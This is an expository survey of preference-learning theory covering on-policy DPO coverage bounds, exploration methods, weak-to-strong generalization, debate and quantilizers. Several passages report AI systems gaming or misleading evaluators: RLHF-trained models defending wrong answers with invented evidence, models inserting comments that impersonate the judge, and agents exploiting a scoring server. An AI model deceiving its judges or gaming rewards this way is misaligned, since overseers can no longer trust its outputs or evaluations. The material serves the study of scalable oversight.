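The starting model gives proof C once in a thousand responses, so another 10,000 pairs from it would add only about 20 that compare C with another proof. If the first labels favour C and training raises its probability to 5%, 10,000 pairs from the trained model would add about 950.

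*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim and colleagues, turns this observation into a theorem about on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy gives pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new labels. The penalty for drift always refers to the starting model $\pi_0$. The candidate policies have the linear softmax form

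$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(y)},$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the list of features of a response and $\theta$ is a list of weights. The target is the regularised optimum, with weights $\theta^*$.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and $\theta^*$ after $k$ rounds. Let $C(r)$ be the worst feature coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$ of it. At distance zero the policy is the target, so $C(0) = 1$, and $C(r)$ is never more than $e^{2r}$. With $n$ comparisons per round and a drift penalty of $\eta$, the bound for one round is roughly

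$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{\eta^2 n},$$

leaving out logarithms and other factors that stay nearly the same from round to round. A smaller distance gives a smaller $C$, which makes the next distance smaller still.

The table shows this formula's results with a penalty of 0.2, a starting distance of 5 and 250,000 comparisons per round. The results are for the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
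|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 19 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 1.1 | 0.010 |

If the engineers drew all 750,000 pairs from the starting model instead, the same formula would give a distance of 0.86. Further rounds would hardly help the on-policy learner, because its coverage is already nearly perfect and only batch size limits its accuracy.

A batch of 20,000 would be too small to start this process, because the formula gives a distance of 5.2 after one round, which is no better than the starting distance. Kim and colleagues also show that if coverage worsens fast enough with distance, the engineers can use smaller batches in the middle rounds. Labels are most valuable at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

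### How many comparisons this saves

Let $R$ be the largest possible starting distance and $C$ the coverage coefficient at that distance. To bring the distance down to $\varepsilon$, an offline learner needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

At an error of 0.01, the offline count is $10{,}000\,C$. In the on-policy count, the term with $C$ is about $4.6\,C$, but it is larger than the term with $R$ only when $C$ is above roughly $2{,}000R^2$.

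For $R = 6$, $C$ can be as high as about 163,000. At that value, on-policy DPO needs about a million comparisons and the offline learner needs 1.6 billion, about 1,600 times as many. If $C$ is only 1,000, on-policy DPO needs 360,000 and the offline learner needs 10 million, 28 times as many. These counts omit constants and the number of features.

The error here is a distance between weights, not regret. The KL divergence from the target is at most the square of this distance, so if the error is 0.01, the penalised regret is at most $0.0001\eta$.

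The theorem assumes that the features are known, that some linear softmax policy matches the target exactly, and that every feature varies across the target's responses. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards, since training on another judge's labels would converge to that judge's preferences. Rewards must stay within a fixed range, or the bound gains another exponential factor. The first batch must contain at least on the order of $C$ comparisons.

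### What happened in experiments

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise TL;DR posts. In each of five rounds of on-policy DPO, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labelled two new summaries per prompt. Offline DPO instead made five passes through the first round's labels. On-policy DPO reached much higher win rates and reward scores, averaged over five runs, while offline DPO levelled off early and then declined. But the on-policy models also learned from five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better coverage from the effect of more data.

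A second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and another reward model as the judge. The researchers measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. The starting model won 32.0% of comparisons, and offline DPO raised this to 41.3% after three passes. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on some other tests, including one of truthfulness (57.2 against 55.5).

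New comparisons don't help if the training method lets drift accumulate. REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward directly, penalises drift from the previous round's policy instead of from the starting model. With a fixed penalty $\eta$, $K$ perfect rounds multiply each starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{Kr/\eta}$, which is the same as dividing the penalty by $K$. With enough rounds, the policy gives only the highest-reward response. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts the reward already learned in earlier rounds kept improving and reached 44.1%. These differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

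### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Engineers could also choose which kinds of response to compare instead of using whatever the model produces. In the earlier example with three features, only one pair in a thousand varied the unfamiliar method, so $D^2$ was 1,000 for a proof that used it. If a third of the pairs varied each feature, $D^2$ would be 3 for that proof and 9 for a proof with all three features. Pairs that vary several features at once can lower $D^2$ further.

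The best such choice, called a G-optimal design, is the sampling distribution that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that when a learner observes rewards directly and there are $d$ features, some design brings the counterpart of $D^2$ down to $d$ for every response. For preferences, Kim and colleagues first find a design over the responses to each prompt, centring the features because labels reveal only differences, and then choose how often to use each prompt. The resulting coefficient is at most $d^2$ for every response to every prompt.

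The algorithm runs for two rounds, each drawing half of its data from the current policy and half from the design. The first round measures every feature well enough to produce a policy with good coverage of the target. In the second round, responses from that policy make the estimates precise. The method needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, with no factor of $C$, but it measures error only in the features that the target policy varies.

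To use this design, engineers must know the features of every possible response and solve a separate optimisation for each prompt. They must also be able to obtain any response the design selects. For example, it may require a proof that uses an unfamiliar method, which someone would have to write or sample from a model. Kim and colleagues didn't include the design in their experiments.

### Responses the starting model almost never gives

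On-policy DPO can't learn to favor a response it has never sampled. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* using an example with two possible responses and a starting model that rarely gives the better one. Most pairs contain two copies of the common response, so labeling them gives no information about which response is better, and the next policy is no more likely to give the better one.

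Suppose each round uses one pair and the drift penalty $\eta$ is below about 0.087. For the first

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\eta)}$$

rounds, there is a constant probability that every policy so far has a penalised regret of at least 1/8. This is about 134,000 rounds for a penalty of 0.01 and 36 billion for 0.005. Kim and colleagues cite this result as a limit on any learner, but it covers only DPO in its offline, iterative and online forms. A learner that could choose its pairs would compare the two responses immediately.

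Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit that applies to a much wider range of algorithms. The learner may sample from the starting model or from any linear softmax policy, and it may choose which responses to have scored. But it discovers a response's features only by drawing that response. The hard problem has one prompt and one hidden good response. If rewards span a range of 1 and there are at least $1/\eta^3$ features, any successful algorithm must either ask for scores on at least an eighth as many responses as exist or draw at least on the order of

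$$\min\left\{C,\ e^{1/(2\eta)}\right\}$$

responses. Here $C$ is the maximum ratio between the regularised optimum and the starting model.

The learner could guess weights that make the hidden response common, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Otherwise it has to keep drawing from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ draws. Collecting new data therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the starting model. However, the bound is on the number of draws, not labels, and drawing a response usually costs much less than having a person judge it.

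### What deliberate exploration adds

An offline learner should be pessimistic because no later label will correct an overestimate, but an online learner can be optimistic because it collects new labels. If C's reward could be anything from −3 to 3, an optimistic learner gives C and asks the judge. If C isn't good, the labels show this and the learner stops giving it.

Xie and colleagues build this principle into DPO by adding one term to the loss. The term lowers the probability of responses already drawn from the starting model. This makes other responses more likely, so the policy samples them during training unless the preference labels favor other responses over them. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the starting model. Drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring, even when the starting model covers the target well.

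The method, called XPO, has a guarantee that replaces $C$ with the coverability of the policy class $\Pi$:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_y\ \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$ would give for every candidate policy. If there are only two responses, sampling them equally often makes $C_{\text{cov}}$ at most 2, no matter how rarely the starting model gives the better one. XPO needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring a factor that depends on the reward range.

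Exploration helps much less when responses are unrelated. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses and, for each one, the candidate policies include a policy that always gives it. Coverability is then a million, because any sampling distribution must give at least one response with probability at most one in a million.

In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with a preference model as the judge, XPO scored higher than iterative DPO on two chat benchmarks (29.4 to 27.3 and 27.2 to 24.9). Retraining with a different random seed could change these scores by 3 or 4 points, so the gains may be due to chance.

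Running XPO exactly may also be impossible, because the extra term makes the loss non-convex and ordinary training may not find its minimum. Foster and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly, that no algorithm that draws every scored response from linear softmax policies can always both use few labels and finish in polynomial time. This rules out any solution that changes only the training loss.

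Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids the obstacle by drawing many responses and labelling only a few. It first draws pairs from the starting model and labels a pair only when the two responses' features differ in a way that earlier pairs didn't cover. In the proof example, it would soon stop labelling pairs that differ only in whether they justify their steps, but it would label a pair whose responses differed in their use of the unfamiliar method. It then fits a reward model and uses it to choose among further draws, except where the labelled pairs leave the reward estimate too uncertain.

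The number of labels grows with $d^2$ and doesn't depend on $C$. The number of draws is proportional to $C$, as the lower bound requires, and to the square of the number of labels, so the guarantee requires far more draws than is practical. Even after training, each response from the resulting policy can take about $C$ draws from the starting model. The analysis uses numerical scores, but Foster and colleagues note that the algorithm extends readily to preferences.

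Exploring one step at a time can reduce the number of draws. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the starting model makes each of 20 choices correctly half the time. A learner that can return to a partial response and retry the next step needs about two tries to get a correct continuation. In Foster and colleagues' algorithm, the number of draws depends on this per-step ratio of 2 instead of the whole-response ratio of a million. The algorithm assumes that the optimal policy has the linear softmax form at every token, which doesn't follow from having linear rewards for whole responses.

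### When greedy sampling is enough

Some online learners need no exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that fits a reward function to all the labels so far and uses the regularised optimum for that function as the next policy. Like XPO, it compares one response from the current policy with one from the starting model. The total penalised regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, up to a factor that measures the complexity of the reward class. Earlier guarantees of this order required optimism. The result also holds when preferences don't follow from any single reward function, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

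The drift penalty makes this possible because it limits how many times more likely the target can be than the starting model to give any response. But the regret bound includes that limit as a factor. When rewards span a range of 1, the limit is $e^{1/\eta}$, which is 2.7 for a penalty $\eta$ of 1 but 485 million for a penalty of 0.05.

Greedy sampling is therefore enough when the penalty keeps the target close to the starting model. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found that it did about as well as more elaborate methods. When the penalty is weak, the guarantee becomes useless in practice. On-policy DPO can then fail for an exponentially long time, as Xie and colleagues show with their two-response problem.

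### Whether training goes beyond the base model's samples

In related work on reasoning models, researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems that the base model it started from couldn't solve in many attempts. Most of this work uses verifiable rewards instead of preferences, where a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs the code.

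The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It is closely related to coverage. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that draws only from its correct solutions has a response coverage coefficient of 100, the same as the earlier policy that drew from the best 1% of responses. At that rate, at least one of 64 attempts succeeds 47% of the time.

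In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the base models' samples already include the reasoning paths of the trained models. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training progressed. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results, and none came close to making full use of the base model. Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's responses, did add new reasoning patterns. This fits the theory, because the teacher supplies responses the base model may almost never give.

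A trained model can be more reliable and still solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 90% but lowered pass@64 from 96% to 90%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one model. The drop in pass@64 could also be a single problem, since the two scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

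*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved each problem within 64 random attempts. Single random attempts already succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these problems weren't a hard test of coverage. The paper also found that much of the benefit came from better answer formatting, although longer training modestly improved reasoning.

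By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of training problems can help a model go beyond its base model. It agrees that standard training has no mechanism for this, because a problem on which every attempt fails provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. Training on easier problems first could make some attempts succeed. Suppose a hard problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, one attempt in 32 succeeds, and the model can then learn from the hard problem directly.

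Whether that counts as going beyond the base model depends on $k$, the number of attempts. With 64 attempts, the base model has less than a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, so the trained model seems to have gained a new ability. With a million attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve it. Tests with 64 attempts therefore can't show whether a solution was absent from the base model's distribution or just rare. The difference between a probability of one in 100 and one in 100,000 affects the compute needed for training more than whether the probability is exactly zero.

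The results may not carry over to preference training. When every attempt at a problem fails, a program that checks only final answers gives them all the same score. A judge can still prefer the attempt that came closer, as people did when they compared early clips of a robot that couldn't yet do a backflip. Preference training can make progress before the first success if the judge can tell which failure is better.

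## Whether the limit rules out aligning systems that exceed humans

If judges can't tell which answer is better, their comparisons stop being useful, and this is the main worry about training systems that exceed humans. The theory of coverage seems to support a stronger conclusion, that preference data can't align such systems at all. Here, aligning a system means training it to get a high true reward, where the true reward reflects what people would want if they fully understood each response. The argument has four steps:

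1. An offline guarantee is useful only against policies that the preference data covers.
2. Preference data doesn't cover behaviour beyond human level.
3. Therefore, no useful offline guarantee reaches behaviour beyond human level.
4. Therefore, preference data can't align systems that exceed humans.

The claim about offline guarantees is correct in the worst case if "covers" includes responses whose rewards can be determined from the labels and the reward class together.

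Preference data can cover behaviour beyond human level, because its coverage depends on which responses are sampled, not on how well humans perform. As an earlier example showed, a pessimistic learner can be guaranteed to beat human experts if enough of the model's own samples are better than theirs. But preference data doesn't cover responses that its sources almost never produce. If neither the model nor any human can write a proof of some theorem, judges will never see one to label.

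Even if the other steps are correct, it doesn't follow that preference data can't align systems that exceed humans. Success is possible without a guarantee, and Brown and colleagues' simulated robots did much better than the slow runs they learned from. The missing guarantee still matters to a team that needs to know whether a system is safe before releasing it.

The conclusion also extends a limit that applies to offline data to all preference data, but engineers can collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Suppose each round of training produces a policy that draws from the best 1% of the previous policy's responses. Each round needs a coverage coefficient of only 100, but after three rounds the coefficient relative to the first model is a million.

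### When more comparisons add no information

A better argument starts from the labels instead of the responses:

1. Guarantees for preference learning, offline or on-policy, assume that the labels follow the true reward.
2. On some tasks where systems exceed humans, judges can't tell a better answer from a merely more convincing one.
3. On those tasks, more comparisons add no information about which answer is better, however well they cover the good answers.
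4. Therefore, no method that relies on those comparisons alone can guarantee a high true reward on those tasks.

The assumption about labels is easy to overlook because Huang and colleagues build it into their notation, using one function, $r^*$, both to generate the labels and to measure regret. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* assumes an exact judge for its fast on-policy rates. Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is no longer enough for a guarantee if the judges' preferences don't come from a single reward function.

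A variation on the earlier two-problem example shows what happens when this assumption fails. Response $a$ has a reward of 0, and response $b$ has a reward of $g$ in one problem and $-g$ in the other. This time the sampling policy gives $b$ half the time, so the always-$b$ comparator has a coefficient of only 2. But the judge can't assess $b$ and labels every pair by tossing a coin. The labels then have the same distribution in both problems, so any algorithm, however many comparisons it gets, has an expected regret of at least $g/2$ in one of them.

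Most judges do better than a coin. Suppose the judge responds to the true rewards in a share $s$ of pairs and guesses in the rest. The KL divergence between the label distributions in the two problems, for a pair that contains both responses, is then

$$2st\,\text{artanh}(st) \le \frac{s^2 g^2}{2}, \qquad t = \tanh(g/2).$$

With a perfectly attentive judge the limit was $g^2/2$, so guessing reduces it by a factor of $s^2$. The rest of the earlier calculation doesn't change, and it gives

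$$\text{larger expected regret} \;\ge\; 0.18\sqrt{\frac{C/s^2}{n}},$$

provided that rewards can differ by as much as $\sqrt{C/(2s^2n)}$. In this lower bound, an inattentive judge has the same effect as poor coverage. If the judge responds to quality in one pair out of ten, a response that makes up half of the samples is as hard to learn about as one that makes up 1 in 200 would be with an attentive judge.

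More labels can make up for a judge's guessing but not for a systematic bias. Suppose response $b$ is worse than response $a$ by 1, but is so well written that the judge rates it 2 too high. The judge then prefers $b$ in 73% of pairs. An unbiased judge would prefer $b$ just as often if it were truly better by 1. Any algorithm's regrets in these two cases add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

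Pessimism doesn't help, because it guards against uncertainty about the reward, and these labels leave little doubt that $b$ is better. With enough labels, the pessimistic learner always gives $b$, and its regret is 1 if the judge was biased. On-policy comparisons make the policy give $b$ sooner. The guarantee still holds, but only for the reward as the judge perceives it.

### How often people approve wrong answers

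RLHF can produce this kind of bias without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and the model's argument for it. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table compares the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task.

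| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the judges thought of. The programming result is partly due to the training reward, which models received for passing the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their judges mostly relied on a few simple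 tests.

The judges in this study lacked time more than ability. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so more time would have prevented many of the errors. The study therefore shows that labels can become misleading well before a system exceeds its judges, and that optimisation makes this more likely. It doesn't show how well people would judge answers to problems they couldn't solve with any amount of time. The judges also rated single answers instead of comparing pairs.

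### Weak supervisors and stronger students

A judge's errors matter less if the model being trained already knows the right answer and needs only a rough indication of what people want. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

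$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, half of the gap is recovered.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF.

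This approach can avoid the repaired argument because the student learned from other data before it saw the weak labels. If it learned to represent correctness but not its supervisor's particular mistakes, correctness may be the simplest explanation of the labels. But a more capable student could also represent "what this judge will approve", which fits the labels better. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, so imitating the supervisor's errors may be harder to avoid than in their experiments. They also note that their models had read a great deal of human-level work during pretraining, while nothing comparable may exist for superhuman work.

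In later theory, too, success depends on the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the student so long that it overfits to the weak labels.

In 2026, Anthropic reported recovering far more of the gap on a chat dataset, using small Qwen models as teacher and student. Two of its researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Agents running the company's Claude models then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the agents, and recovered 97%. The Decoder reported that the improvement disappeared in production. The agents could submit their attempts to a server for scoring, and according to Anthropic's technical account, they exploited the scoring in unexpected ways. Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, so nobody could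 run the same search on a task where only the weak supervisor's labels exist.

### Helping the judge with debate

Another response is to improve the labels. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

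Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. With debate, it also saw a critique from a copy of the model that earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

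| System | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained without a critic, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Model trained with debate, at its peak | 74.7% |
| Model trained with an automatic answer checker, at its peak | 77.3% |

Both models trained on the judge's verdicts became better at the task than the judge, so a judge can train models that outperform it. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with correct answers. More importantly, accuracy under debate stayed near its peak, while the baseline's accuracy fell as its reward kept rising.

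Poor coverage can't easily explain that fall, because the judge scored fresh solutions from the current policy throughout training. The baseline model had learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Exploitation developed faster when the judge chose between two solutions, as in RLHF, than when it assessed one at a time.

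The critic can exploit the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every prompt. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and think exploitation is the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. They also found that a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly.

Debate doesn't help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles without training them. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, and the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and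 the judge checked less for itself once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

For human judges, the evidence is encouraging but weak. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison experiment where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

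The debate percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. The improvement was statistically significant, but a 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes chance. If the true accuracy is 57.6%, $s$ is about 0.15, and learning from these judges would take about 43 times as many labels as learning from perfect ones. Even this estimate assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so that they cancel out over many labels.

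Combining judges can help for the same reason. Carro and colleagues regrouped the human judgments into votes weighted by confidence, and accuracy after debate reached 65.3%. But votes among AI judges gained little, even with seven judges instead of three. *SLMJury* (2026) gives an explanation. If each of $K$ judges errs with probability $\epsilon$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the group's average error is

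$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big].$$

Using seven judges instead of one reduces the variance by 86% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. In tests, the best panel of three AI judges scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Rhetoric can also give human judges a shared bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or early framing moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Between two evenly matched sides, that has the same effect as adding about 0.35 to one side's reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. The true effect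 may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

### The best case for assistance and the best case against it

Supporters of assisted judging can argue that assistance doesn't have to make people as capable as the system. Suppose a judge can't find the mistake in a 1,000-line proof but can check any one line with 90% accuracy. Without help, the judge guesses and $s$ is zero. If a critic always points to the line most likely to be wrong, the judge labels the proof correctly 90% of the time. Then $s$ is 0.8, and learning takes only about 1.6 times as many labels as with a perfect judge. The critic also improves as the system does, unlike a human working alone.

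Sceptics doubt that most important questions are like this. A forecast of a policy's effects over 30 years, for example, may have no single line that a judge can check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better RLHF methods could fix from those that need something other than RLHF. Casper and colleagues put mistakes due to limited time or attention in the first group. But they consider two other limitations fundamental: people can't evaluate difficult tasks well, and a system can mislead them. They still recommend using RLHF, but alongside other safeguards.

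The sceptics' most serious argument is that optimising for approval exploits the judges' errors. A bias that affects one answer in a thousand hardly matters when people judge ordinary samples, but a policy optimised for approval can learn to trigger it every time. If the same judges evaluate the finished system, they will approve of those answers.

Experiments so far can't settle this disagreement, because researchers need correct answers to score the judges. They can hide the answers from the judges or use weaker judges, but a person or program must still be able to check them. The results therefore support assistance on tasks where checking is possible, such as mathematics and programming. Applying them to tasks no one can check requires an assumption the experiments don't test. The repaired argument has a similar gap, since nobody has shown which tasks judges would still fail with the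 best assistance.

### Staying within coverage as a safety measure

So far, coverage has been a limit on what a system can learn to do well, but it can also limit harm. If a policy never gives any response more than 100 times as often as a familiar policy does, it can't cause more than 100 times the expected harm. Jessica Taylor built a method on this idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks a base policy's responses by estimated reward and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of always taking the best. For any harm $c(y) \ge 0$,

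$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,c\right] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[c],$$

where $\mu$ is the base policy. With $q = 1\%$, the expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same limit for every possible harm has a higher expected estimated reward.

Unlike the regret bounds, this limit holds even when the labels are inaccurate. In the earlier example, the model's answers average 0.80 in 2% of cases and 0.40 otherwise. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is misleading and has a true reward of 0, but the judge scores these answers highest, followed by the good answers.

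| Responses drawn from | Misleading answers | Good answers | Expected true reward | Limit on increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.1% | 2% | 0.41 | None |
| Top 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.48 | 10 times |
| Top 2.1% | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.76 | 48 times |
| Top 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.72 | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 times |

Moderate selection nearly doubles the true reward, even though the judge is wrong about the highest-scoring answers. Stronger selection makes those answers common. The engineers can't tell from the judge's scores where to stop, but they know the maximum number of times more common selection could have made any kind of answer.

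The same limit applies to good responses. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ solves it at most once in 10,000. A policy that solves it every time must give the solution a million times as often as the base policy does, so the hundredfold limit on harm no longer applies. Improving in stages doesn't avoid this, because three rounds of drawing from the top 1% can make a rare solution or a rare harm a million times as common. Choosing each step of a plan separately has the same problem, since ten choices from the top 1% can multiply the probability of a harmful plan by up to $100^{10}$.

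Pessimism alone doesn't provide this protection, because it guarantees low regret against covered policies without requiring the trained policy to be covered. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, for example, the pessimistic learner usually chose a response that appeared in no comparison. The chi-squared penalty comes closer to providing it. With the settings compared earlier, its ideal policy can raise harm at most elevenfold, while a KL penalty of the same strength allows up to a 22,000-fold rise.

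A limit on the average ratio is less protective than one on the maximum. If a harmful response has probability $p$ under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its probability under the new policy to $\sqrt{C_\pi\, p}$. If $p$ is one in a million and $C_\pi = 100$, that limit is one in 100. With a maximum ratio of 100, the limit is one in 10,000.

The main objection to relying on any of these limits is that a harm that is rare under the base policy can be too common after a hundredfold increase. Suppose a base policy gives seriously dangerous advice once in 10 million responses. A service that gives 100 million responses a day would give such advice about 10 times a day with the base policy and up to 1,000 times with a quantilizer at 1%. For a harm that must never happen, such as help with a weapon that could kill millions, even the base rate may be too high.

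The limit also depends on a base rate that someone has to measure. To keep the rate of a harm below one in a million after drawing from the top 1%, the base rate must be below one in 100 million. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million sampled responses, none of them harmful, and judges who could recognise the harm.
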